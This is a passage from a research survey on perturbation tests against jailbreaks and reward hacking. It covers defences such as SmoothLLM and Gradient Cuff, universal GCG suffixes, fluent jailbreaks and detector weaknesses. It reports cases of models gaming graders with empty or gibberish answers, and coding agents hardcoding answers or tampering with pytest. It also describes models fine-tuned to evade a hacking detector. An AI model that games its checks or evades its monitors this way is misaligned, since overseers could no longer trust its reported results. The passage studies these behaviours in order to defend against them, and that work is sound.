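Without a defence, a reply took 0.41 seconds. SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff each needed 110 replies per prompt, but generating the replies in parallel kept the response time to about ten times normal.

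SmoothLLM looks worse here than in the experiments of Robey and colleagues, partly because this comparison counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters, which often makes a request too garbled to produce anything harmful, but a confused answer still counts as a success. When GPT-4 judged the answers, 24% of attacks across six types succeeded against SmoothLLM, compared with 32% for the perplexity filter, 13% for Gradient Cuff and 46% with no defence.

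The 0% for harmless prompts is also misleading. SmoothLLM refused none of them, but it answered garbled versions of the questions, and its MMLU accuracy was close to guessing. Lighter settings reduce accuracy less. Robey and colleagues found that with 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in blocks, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

Gradient Cuff detects steep slopes, which aren't specific to optimized prompts. A harmless prompt gets an answer with or without noise, so its slope is close to zero, but a harmful request that only just avoids refusal has a steep slope however it was written. Two of the six attack types involved no search. One translated the request into another language, and the other encoded it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Vicuna with Gradient Cuff refused 81% of the translated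 requests and 100% of the Base64 ones.

### Suffixes that work on many requests

Some GCG suffixes work on requests the search never used. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma2, each optimized against a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

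The explanation involves attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Between the user's message and the reply, chat software inserts a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, nearly all successful jailbreaks failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect. When they copied the attention output at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

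They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last of these tokens. GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request's contribution shrank. Across 350 suffixes, those that worked on more requests tended to contribute more, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the later layers. The pattern held even among attempts the model refused. If a suffix largely displaces the request at the point where the reply begins, the exact wording of the request should matter less.

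A suffix that dominates attention by a wide margin might also be sturdier, because it could lose a few tokens and still dominate. In Carlini and Wagner's dropout experiments on images, the attacks that survived random changes to the network also transferred well to other networks. But a suffix's dominance could depend on an exact combination of tokens, and then a typo would break it as easily as any other suffix.

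The attention measurements can't settle this because they vary the request but not the suffix. A direct test would group suffixes by how many requests they work on, change the same number of characters in each suffix, and compare how often they still work on the request they were built for. It would also show whether the few successes left after many character changes come mainly from the suffixes that work on the most requests.

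Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the suffix's influence inside the model without altering the text, by scaling down the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the tokens before the reply. They tested this on prompts selected so that about 60% succeeded without the change. With it, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about two percentage points.

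### Fluent jailbreaks

PAIR uses one language model to write a jailbreak in ordinary language and revise it based on the target's responses until a judge gives it a high enough score. Its prompts are therefore optimized artifacts too, but they resist character changes much better than GCG suffixes do. On a shared set of harmful requests, Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 82% to 47%. On GPT-4, PAIR's success rate fell from 50% to 25%.

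A PAIR prompt works through what it says, such as a story or a false justification, and a reader can still follow a story with a few misspelled words. The search only considers fluent prompts, and many wordings of the same story may work about equally well, so the search has found a wide peak in the score. Fluent prompts also give perplexity filters little to detect. In the same tests, the filter lowered PAIR's success on Vicuna by just one percentage point.

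AutoDAN, which also searches for readable prompts, gave even clearer results on Vicuna, where neither SmoothLLM nor the perplexity filter stopped more than 2% of its prompts (see table). On Llama2, all three defences led to refusal rates above 80%, so the outcome also depends heavily on the model.

The fragility of GCG suffixes therefore depends on the constraints on the search. The natural response is to change wording more than spelling. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues for this, noting that character changes give only moderate protection against PAIR and make ordinary answers worse. Wording changes would have to disrupt a misleading story while leaving an honest request intact, which is harder than disrupting gibberish.

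### Searching for prompts that pass

On images, attackers could usually defeat a defence by adding it to the search's objective, but the first attempts on text were less successful. Jain and colleagues had GCG optimize for low perplexity as well as compliance, and its success rate generally fell toward that of requests with no suffix. Their strongest version worked 52% of the time, but only 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. Robey and colleagues found that suffixes built against a stand-in for SmoothLLM were no better at defeating SmoothLLM than ordinary suffixes.

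Hu and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that also work under noise, much as expectation over transformation does for images. The median gradient norm on Vicuna fell from 876 to 636, still far above the threshold of 131, and the refusal rate barely changed. A version of PAIR that received feedback from the defence lowered the refusal rate from 69% to 36%.

These results could reflect weak search programs as much as strong defences. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that better text optimizers might make language models as hard to defend as image models. In 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks to overcome most of the published jailbreak defences they tested.

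## Reward-hacked responses under rewording

Training against an automatic grader usually produces readable answers, and readable text tolerates typos fairly well, as the fluent jailbreaks do. Rewording changes the text more but keeps its content, so an answer's score should stay about the same unless it depended on style.

### Rewording the answers of a trained model

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this prediction on process reward models, which grade each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. They trained a small language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Its only reward was the score from Skywork-1.5B, a grader that estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. During training the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers never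 got above 3% to 4%.

They then collected the trained model's answers to problems from the 2025 competition, which it had not trained on, and reworded the answers without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's answers averaged a reward of 0.246. The trained model's averaged 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. Training therefore added 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

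The paper reports no reworded answers from the untrained model, so it isn't clear how much reward any answer would lose from rewording. If rewording had lowered the untrained model's average by 0.02, to 0.226, the gain measured on reworded answers would be 0.246, and style would account for 38% of the original gain instead of 43%. If the untrained model's answers had lost the same fraction of their reward as the trained model's did, style's share would be 26%. Some of the loss may also come from selection on error, because training favours answers that the grader happens to overrate.

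Calling the part that survived "content" overstates its quality. Accuracy stayed near zero on the training problems, so correct solutions can't explain much of the remaining 0.226. Elaborate but wrong reasoning still looks elaborate after rewording. Rewording also replaces the original style with GPT-4o's, and if the grader scores that style highly, some of the surviving reward is due to style. The 43% could therefore be too high or too low.

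### How ordinary answers respond

Tiwari and colleagues measured the effect of rewording on ordinary solutions, but with larger graders. The average score fell by 0.02 on the 7B version of Skywork, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and by 0.01 on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A drop of 0.169 is about three standard deviations larger than the average drop on the 7B Skywork grader.

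The smaller Skywork grader may be less stable, though. In another of the paper's experiments, optimized strings raised its reward to 0.95 but the 7B version's only to 0.35. The 0.169 is also an average over many answers, so it is evidence about the training run as a whole. To flag individual answers, a tester would need true and false positive rates, which the paper doesn't report.

Reward models that grade ordinary chat answers can be quite sensitive to rewording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models still score the better of two answers higher after a language model paraphrases the question and both answers. For a reward model with standard training, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on chat and reasoning questions and by 12 points on safety questions. These figures understate how many preferences changed, because some pairs went from wrong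 to right.

Format had a larger effect. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct answer had its final result in a box and every wrong answer had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. Nobody had optimized these answers against the graders, so a tester who had no baseline of unoptimized answers could easily mistake a grader's ordinary instability for reward hacking.

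Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. This reduced the loss of accuracy under paraphrase from 5.0 to 1.4 points on chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety, but on reasoning the loss rose from 4.9 to 5.5. Such training would make the rewording test less useful. If a grader's scores don't depend on phrasing, optimizing against it will favour exploits that don't depend on phrasing either, and rewording won't remove those.

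### Searching for the rewording that does most damage

How the tester chooses the rewording also matters. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a program that searches for paraphrases that flip a reward model's preference. In each round, it finds the five tokens in each answer that most affect the preference, and GPT-4o rewrites the text at those places without changing the meaning. The program stops when the preference flips or after 15 rounds.

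On the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a search over rewordings flipped 41% of the initially correct preferences in a set of conversations about harmful requests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it flipped 63% of the initially correct preferences, which made up only 28% of pairs. Similarly, the classification of a natural image usually survives random noise but not changes chosen to mislead the classifier. A tester who keeps rewording an honest answer until its score falls will often succeed, so the test should use rewordings chosen without looking at the score.

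Each pair that the search produced is itself an optimized artifact. A classifier trained to recognize these pairs from the reward model's internal activity did poorly on the raw activity, with an AUROC of 0.55 for paraphrased pairs in the harmful-request set. It reached 0.99 when a sparse autoencoder first converted the activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The classifier had to tell these pairs from the original ones, so it may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing as well as the instability. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, the AUROC fell to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 95% to 73%.

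This method needs no perturbed copies, but it does need damaging paraphrases to train on. The study doesn't test whether a second, random rewording would restore the original preference. If it usually did, these paraphrases would be fragile in the same way as adversarial images.

### Comparing changes of format with changes of content

Akter and colleagues call their comparison of format changes with content changes the Evaluator Stress Test. It uses five changed versions of each kind. The format changes turn paragraphs into bullet points, remove headings or alter other markup, while keeping the length within 5%. The content changes paraphrase the text or extract its key information, while keeping the layout. Each set gives a score drop, and the test combines the two in the ratio

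G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

where ε is presumably a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The test flags a response if G is above 0.6, which should mean that the score depends more on format than on content.

Both kinds of version must pass two automatic checks that they preserve the original's meaning. One model scores how similar the version is to the original, and the score must be above 0.85. Another estimates the probability that each text implies the other, which must be above 0.7 in both directions. In a sample of 100 versions of each kind, human raters agreed 87% of the time that the meaning was the same.

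These checks create a problem for the content changes. A paraphrase that passes them changes the wording but keeps the content, so the loss it causes measures sensitivity to wording. Tiwari and colleagues count this loss as evidence of style. Suppose an answer owes its grade to impressive stock phrases, and paraphrasing removes them and lowers the grade. That drop would point to reward hacking in their experiment, but in the Evaluator Stress Test it increases Δ_content, lowers G and makes the answer look more honest.

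### The ratio on worked examples

The two summaries that Akter and colleagues use as examples also show a problem with the formula. For the repetitive summary full of bullet points, reformatting lowered the judge's score by 0.31 and the content changes raised it by 0.12. Δ_content is therefore negative, and G is 0.31/0.19, or 1.63, although the paper says that G lies between 0 and 1. G falls outside that range whenever one drop is positive and the other negative. The table shows what the formula gives in several cases, ignoring ε.

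| Case | Δ_format | Δ_content | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive summary | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |
| Clear summary | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Repetitive summary, if content changes had raised its score by 0.40 (invented) | 0.31 | −0.40 | −3.44 |
| Average effects, as the paper describes them | −0.23 | 0.08 | 1.53 |
| Average effects with both signs reversed | 0.23 | −0.08 | 1.53 |

The test still sorts the two real summaries correctly. But in the invented case, the content changes raise the score even more and the ratio turns negative, so the test misses a response that depends just as heavily on its format. Setting negative drops to zero would make G equal 1 in both cases and keep it within its range, but the definition doesn't include this step.

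A separate difficulty is that G is a ratio, so reversing the signs of both drops leaves it unchanged. Akter and colleagues report that format changes, such as converting paragraphs to bullets and adding headings, increased scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing decreased them by 0.08. A rise counts as a negative drop, so the drops are −0.23 and 0.08, opposite in sign to those of the repetitive summary. G is 1.53 for these drops and would still be 1.53 if both signs were reversed.

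If a response loses points when its bullets are removed, its score probably depended on them. A gain from adding bullets means instead that the judge rewards bullets and the response hadn't taken full advantage of that. The paper may have misstated the direction of the average effect. A test that only removed formatting would avoid the ambiguity.

The size of the drops is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state their scale. On a ten-point scale, the judge graded the repetitive summary 3.1 points higher than people did. Reformatting removed a tenth of that gap if the 0.31 drop is on the same scale, or all of it if the drop is on a scale from 0 to 1.

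Akter and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far the judge overrates a flagged response. With their threshold of 0.6 and an allowance of 0.15 for errors in the meaning checks, the main part of the bound is

overrating ≥ 1.5 × Δ_content − 0.15

For the repetitive summary, this gives a bound of −0.33, which doesn't establish that the judge overrated it. The bound is positive only if Δ_content exceeds 0.1, so it is least informative when paraphrasing leaves the score unchanged or raises it. The proof also depends on the unstated assumption that the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted versions.

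### Error rates and attempts at evasion

Akter and colleagues report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall (the true positive rate) on 1,200 human-labeled responses, about 17% of which were exploitative. Precision would be lower where exploitation is rarer. The reported figures are for three detectors combined: the Evaluator Stress Test, one that tracks how closely the judge's scores agree with human ratings, and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning.

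The two headline figures also match the results for summaries graded by GPT-4, the best of the eight task-judge pairs. An average over all eight can't equal the best result unless all eight are the same. Elsewhere the paper reports 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full combination, which seem more likely to be the overall results. Without the Evaluator Stress Test, these fall to 68.1% and 70.8%, so the perturbation test adds a useful but modest gain of about four percentage points to each.

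The test generalized fairly well to other changes. Akter and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and tried three kinds of change they had not used in development: changing the formality of the tone, reordering sentences, and adding or removing connectives such as "however". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.734 to 0.709.

The paper also reports results for agents in games and robot simulations, where precision was 78.4% and recall 81.7%. A perturbation test there would slightly change the simulated physics, which should stop an agent from gaining reward from a bug. But the six detectors the paper describes for these tasks examine rewards, actions and the integrity of the reward program. None changes the simulation to see whether the reward falls, so the results are not evidence for a perturbation test.

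Akter and colleagues tested evasion by fine-tuning models that were given a description of the detector and told to keep exploiting the judge while staying stable under perturbation. The detector's precision fell to 65.9% and its recall to 68.7%, while its false positive rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. A stronger combination, which added a judge with a prompt designed to resist manipulation, had 78.9% precision and 79.1% recall without an attack. When the models tried to evade all of its parts at once, it had 78.1% precision and 74.3% recall.

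These losses are much smaller than those of image detectors under adaptive attack, but the attack was also less direct. A more direct attack, analogous to expectation over transformation, would reward the model for its average score over reformatted versions. This training would favor exploits that survive reformatting over those that don't. Until someone tries this, the small losses show only that a description of the detector and some fine-tuning were not enough to defeat it.

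### Exploits that lie in the content

Many exploits would survive rewording even without deliberate evasion. Besides missing most confident falsehoods, the Evaluator Stress Test on its own detected only 12% of responses that flattered the judge by agreeing with the user, and 18% of those with invented citations. Rewording or reformatting a response doesn't remove its agreement with a user's mistake or its invented citations.

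In another run, Tiwari and colleagues trained the same small model against the Qwen grader, which looks for the first wrong step and gives a solution the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped attempting the problems and always gave the same one-sentence reply, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error for the grader to find.

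They report no rewording test on this reply. It would probably pass one, because other ways of announcing a solution also contain no errors. Many wordings of an empty answer can get about the same reward, so this peak is wide.

An exploit can also be a statement about the answer itself. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, adding a sentence to each answer could change which one the model preferred. For example, the better answer got a warning that it might be harmful, and the worse one got an assurance that it was helpful and safe. Trying up to five such pairs of sentences flipped 36% of the initially correct preferences on the harmful-request set and 85% on TruthfulQA. Rewording may leave the effect in place, because the reworded answers would still contain the warning and the assurance.

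*HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark that could measure how often rewording removes a reward model's preference for an exploitative answer. It contains 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative answers, matched for length, structure and formality. The exploitative answers appeal to fake authority, leave out necessary reasoning, agree too readily with the user, answer a different question, or hide mistakes behind polished writing. Because of the matching, length and layout can't explain why a reward model prefers the bad answer. Researchers could reword both answers in each pair and record how often that preference disappears. It should mostly remain when the bad answer appeals to fake authority or agrees too readily with the user.

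### Large regions of high reward

Tiwari and colleagues present one result as direct evidence against the idea that optimization leads to narrow peaks. They searched for a 100-token string that would raise the Skywork-1.5B grader's reward when appended to wrong solutions. The average reward rose from 0.237 to 0.954 on the eight solutions used in the search, and from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions to problems from the following year. The strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and mathematical connectives such as "therefore".

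They then perturbed the string, plotted the reward as a surface around it, and measured the volume under the surface. The volume was 1.495 around the optimized string and 0.689 around a random string of the same length. They conclude that the reward stays high across a wide region of small changes to the optimized string.

A volume depends on height as well as width. If both surfaces cover the same area, the larger volume means only that the average reward was higher around the optimized string. That string started with a reward of 0.954, so it could have lost more than half of its reward in every direction and still had the larger volume.

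The results for the Qwen grader allow a rough estimate of the loss. With that grader, an optimized one-token string had a reward of 0.355 and a volume of 1.420. If no point on that surface was higher than 0.355, the surface must cover an area of at least 1.420/0.355, or 4.0. If the Skywork surface covers the same area, its average height is at most 1.495/4, or 0.37. The average loss would then be at least 0.58, which would make the Skywork string very fragile as a perturbation test measures it. This estimate assumes that the surfaces have equal areas and that the Qwen string was at the top of its surface, and both assumptions may be wrong.

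Volume is also a poor measure of whether an exploit works. With 100 tokens, the volume on the Qwen grader was 1.570 around the optimized string and 0.421 around a random one, a larger ratio than on Skywork. But the optimized string lowered the reward from 0.658 with no string to 0.437. The random strings probably lowered it more, which would make the optimized one look good by comparison.

Even if the surface is wide in the plotted directions, small losses in thousands of other directions can add up. A more direct test would replace a growing number of randomly chosen tokens in the string and record the average reward at each stage. The baseline should include natural text with a similarly high reward, because the reward of a low-scoring random string can't fall much. These strings might keep most of their reward in such a test, since replacing one "therefore" among many seems unlikely to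 lower it much.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a theoretical link between how flat the reward is around a trained model's weights and how accurately the reward model ranks that model's answers. Penalizing steep slopes during training reduced the exploitation of reward models and of a judge's preference for certain formats. However, a small change to the weights can alter what a model writes in many ways, while a reworded answer keeps the same claims. A model whose reward drops sharply when its weights change could therefore still produce answers that keep their high reward when reworded.

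### Gibberish with a high reward

A search for high-reward responses can reach much higher rewards if the text doesn't have to be readable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write answers, but a program replaced the answers' tokens using a fixed table before the reward model scored them. In one version, the table was a random reordering of the whole vocabulary. The language model received the reward for the scrambled text and gradually learned which of its sentences turned into high-scoring gibberish.

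The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a leading test of reward models. The gibberish received an average reward of 43.78 with the reordered vocabulary and 33.64 with another table, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning response repeated programming terms such as "Concat" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's answer.

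Random tokens averaged a reward of −3.42, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to gibberish in general. Scrambling alone didn't produce high rewards either: before training, answers passed through the reordered vocabulary averaged −18.15. The high rewards came from particular patterns found during training.

At least some of these patterns were fragile. Zhang and colleagues shortened the responses made with the second table and scored them again. The average reward was above 30 at the full length of 2,048 tokens, but fell to about 7 when the last 256 tokens, an eighth of the text, were removed. Every shorter version also scored below GPT-5's average. The reward probably fell because training scored and optimized only complete responses.

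The paper doesn't report how cutting off the last eighth of GPT-5's answers affects their reward, and a good answer that stops mid-sentence might lose a lot too. Truncation changes both the length and the final tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Replacing the same number of tokens at random places would keep the length fixed and test whether the reward depends on the exact arrangement.

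Rewording doesn't work as a test when a reward-hacked response is gibberish, because there is no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. A language model asked to reword it would have to invent an answer or return something close to the original. A tester would have to delete or replace tokens instead, but a person could reject such text without any perturbation, and a perplexity filter probably could too.

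## Changing the evaluator instead of the response

A tester can also keep the artifact the same and change the evaluator. If s₁ is the score that the search raised and s₂ is the score from another evaluator of the same task, the score drop is s₁(x) − s₂(x). This method doesn't require an edit that preserves the content, and it can expose exploits that survive rewording, such as invented citations, if the second evaluator looks the citations up. It fails when both evaluators make the same mistake. Honest work also loses points under a stricter evaluator, so the test still needs a natural baseline.

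### Renaming the objects in a puzzle

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles that described trains and asked for a rule separating the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple checker tests whether the rule labels the listed trains correctly. A model can pass without finding any rule by answering that train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound, and so on.

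To detect this, they score the same answer on a second copy of the puzzle, in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour and other properties. A rule about red cars still passes on the renamed copy, but a list of names fails. Renaming the trains in the puzzle is equivalent to applying the reverse renaming to the answer, so this test changes the evaluator and the response at once. It never wrongly flags a rule that mentions no names.

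The GPT-5 models and Olmo3, which were trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, produced such lists, but the GPT-4 models and Ministral never did. The ten easiest levels had 40 lists and the ten hardest had 458. Helff and colleagues also trained two identical models, one with each checker. A gap between the two scores appeared midway through training with the simple checker and kept growing, but it stayed near zero with the renaming checker.

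### Held-out tests

Most programming tasks have no such exact symmetry, so testers usually run the program on tests that its author never saw. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the tests, so it could copy the expected answers or edit the testing script. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one.

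This rule flagged 14 of the 462 submissions. Human reviewers classed seven as reward hacks and three as heuristics that worked on the visible tests without solving the problem in general. The other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. These false alarms were only about 1% of all honest submissions, but they made up over a quarter of the flags because hacks were so rare.

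The published breakdown lists 14 hacks, so the rule caught half. Of the other seven, four passed every test and three failed even the visible ones. Nine of the 14 hacks came from just nine problems, whose tests contained errors or rejected some valid answers. On some of these problems, an agent could hardly pass without hardcoding the expected answers.

Each of the four honest programs failed exactly one held-out test, so requiring two failures would have removed the false alarms. Gabor and colleagues kept the stricter rule of flagging any program that fails one, because agents often combine a general algorithm with hardcoded answers. Suppose the algorithm handles 95% of cases and the agent hardcodes answers to the visible tests that the algorithm gets wrong. With ten held-out tests, the program has a 60% chance of passing all ten and a 32% chance of failing exactly one. An honest program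 with the same algorithm would do equally well on the held-out tests, because hardcoding raises only the visible score.

Splitting the tests at random leaves the same gaps in both sets. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test because the original tests covered the problem poorly. GPT-5, which read the code instead of running it, raised one false alarm and had no known misses on the problems with sound tests. Held-out tests added little to its review.

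Held-out tests can cover more if they differ in kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks in which the visible tests check features separately and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates was at most 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on some with over 25,000.

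One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary failure, since an agent can build each feature honestly and still not get the features to work together.

### Leaky and strict test setups

A program can also pass by interfering with the software that runs the tests. New test questions don't catch this, because a program that makes every failure look like a pass will pass held-out tests too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions the same and changed how the tests run.

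Their "leaky" setup uses pytest, a common Python testing tool, and lets the submission include extra files. They studied three known ways to cheat it:

- The program can stop the test run early and report success.
- It can return an object that claims to equal anything it is compared with.
- It can include a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

The "strict" setup doesn't use pytest. It calls the solution in a separate process and compares the returned value with the expected answer as text. Exiting early therefore returns no answer, faking equality has no effect, and nothing loads the configuration file.

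Hu and colleagues count a submission as a hack only if it contains one of the three mechanisms, passes the leaky setup and fails the strict one. They require the difference in results because the cheating code may never run, or the solution may be correct without it. They also require the mechanism because the strict setup may reject a program for an unrelated reason.

All 400 of the checked submissions that met the criterion were hacks. If the sample is representative, the share of wrong labels is probably below 1%. The sample covered early exits and configuration files but not the false equality objects, and it can't show how many hacks the criterion misses.

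The criterion misses hardcoded answers, which pass both setups because the questions are the same. It also excludes a case that Gabor and colleagues counted as a hack, in which Gemini edited the testing script but submitted a correct program. This case is excluded because the strict setup measures only whether the program passes, not whether the agent tampered with the test.

The second evaluator should also judge without seeing the first one's verdict. Hu and colleagues had language models review submissions before release, and most of the models let more hacks through when they could see that a submission had passed the leaky tests.

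### A second judge for written answers

Written answers have no strict setup, so researchers compare the judge used in training with a stronger one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a judge marks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint and calculated the share that three stronger judges all rejected.

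With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The starting figures are high partly because selecting new passes also selects the judge's recent mistakes, so the rise is better evidence of hacking than the size of the share. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

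A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong judges compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalized errors or padding. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

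Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked two judges throughout training. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. They don't treat the size of the gap as evidence of hacking, because a judge that is always too generous would also produce a gap. But a constant bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. This pattern could still appear if the stronger judge's errors changed as the answers changed, for example if it increasingly marked down an unfamiliar style.

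### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues then varied the evaluator during training. At each step, they removed a random share of the rubric's criteria and used the rest to grade all the answers to a question. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, in percent, for their largest model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
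|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, well above the late average with dropout, but finding the peak requires the expensive judge. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late medical score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

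This resembles expectation over transformation, with the random changes applied to the evaluator, but it works differently. A rubric score is a weighted sum, so before the training algorithm rescales the scores, dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies an answer's average lead over its competitors by 1 − f. The preferred answer stays the same, and only the noise differs. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the answer's mark on it exceeds the group average, the variance of the lead is

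f(1 − f)·Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The model should therefore learn broad improvements faster than tricks that satisfy one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

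Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes all three 50% of the time, and this version scored better in both subjects at every model size.

### Flat regions in a model's weights

Another way to reduce reward hacking is to keep the evaluator and penalize steep slopes in the reward as the model's weights change, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does. The argument for why this should keep the reward accurate has three steps:

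1. The penalty favours maxima where small changes to the weights barely lower the average reward.
2. Small changes to the weights produce small changes in the responses. If the average reward barely falls, the model should rarely produce two similar responses with very different rewards.
3. If true quality changes gradually, two similar responses have similar quality. A reward model that scores them very differently must be misjudging the difference, so having fewer such pairs removes one source of error.

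The proof assumes that responses vary continuously and follow a bell curve around an average response, but language models choose separate tokens. In mathematics, true quality doesn't change gradually either, since changing one digit can make an answer wrong. The argument also doesn't rule out a flat region where the reward is wrong throughout. The paper reports no known example, but the one-sentence reply that earned full reward in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment may be one.

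A small model trained on school mathematics against an automatic judge started at 37.5% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% when trained without any penalty, but rose to 55.5% with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model and to 67.8% with the slope penalty.

A fragile response can come from a model whose reward is flat with respect to its weights. Suppose a model almost always writes the same string of gibberish. Small changes to its weights leave the string and its reward unchanged, so the maximum is flat, but changing one token of the string might still remove the whole reward. A sturdy response can also come from a model with a steep reward, so a perturbation test on responses can't measure the flatness in this theory.

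### When the detector is fragile

A hacking detector is itself an evaluator, and its score can also depend on small details. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to turn transcripts of agents' work into lists of numbers. They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the agent hacked its task from those numbers. The probe caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate.

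A search for short token sequences that the probe would rate as clean found one with an estimated hacking probability of 0.003. Swapping a single token raised the estimate to 0.877. The sequence was optimized rather than taken from a real transcript, and the swap came from experiments that searched for influential tokens. The result shows that a small edit can sharply change the probe's estimate, but not that random edits to ordinary transcripts would change its classification.

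The probe's detections held up better on real transcripts. Belenky and colleagues had a language model rewrite the agent's reasoning in neutral technical language for 30 hacks that the probe had caught, leaving the agent's commands unchanged. The probe still caught 23 of them, or 77%, though its average estimate fell from 0.891 to 0.617. With only 30 transcripts, the true rate could be from about 59% to 88%. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, since all 30 started as successful detections.

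The probe relies heavily on what agents write about their own work. Removing or shuffling the markers that separate commands from comments lowered its AUROC of 0.947 by at most 0.005, but removing the agent's reasoning lowered it to 0.621. A network trained without the reasoning reached 0.763, so the commands also carry some evidence.

Other detectors respond differently to the same change. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors on data from several sources. Removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of Qwen Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. The source of the transcripts mattered more for the stronger detectors. The best four were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long, tool-using tasks than on the other sources.

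## Model-written text and the drop in its probability

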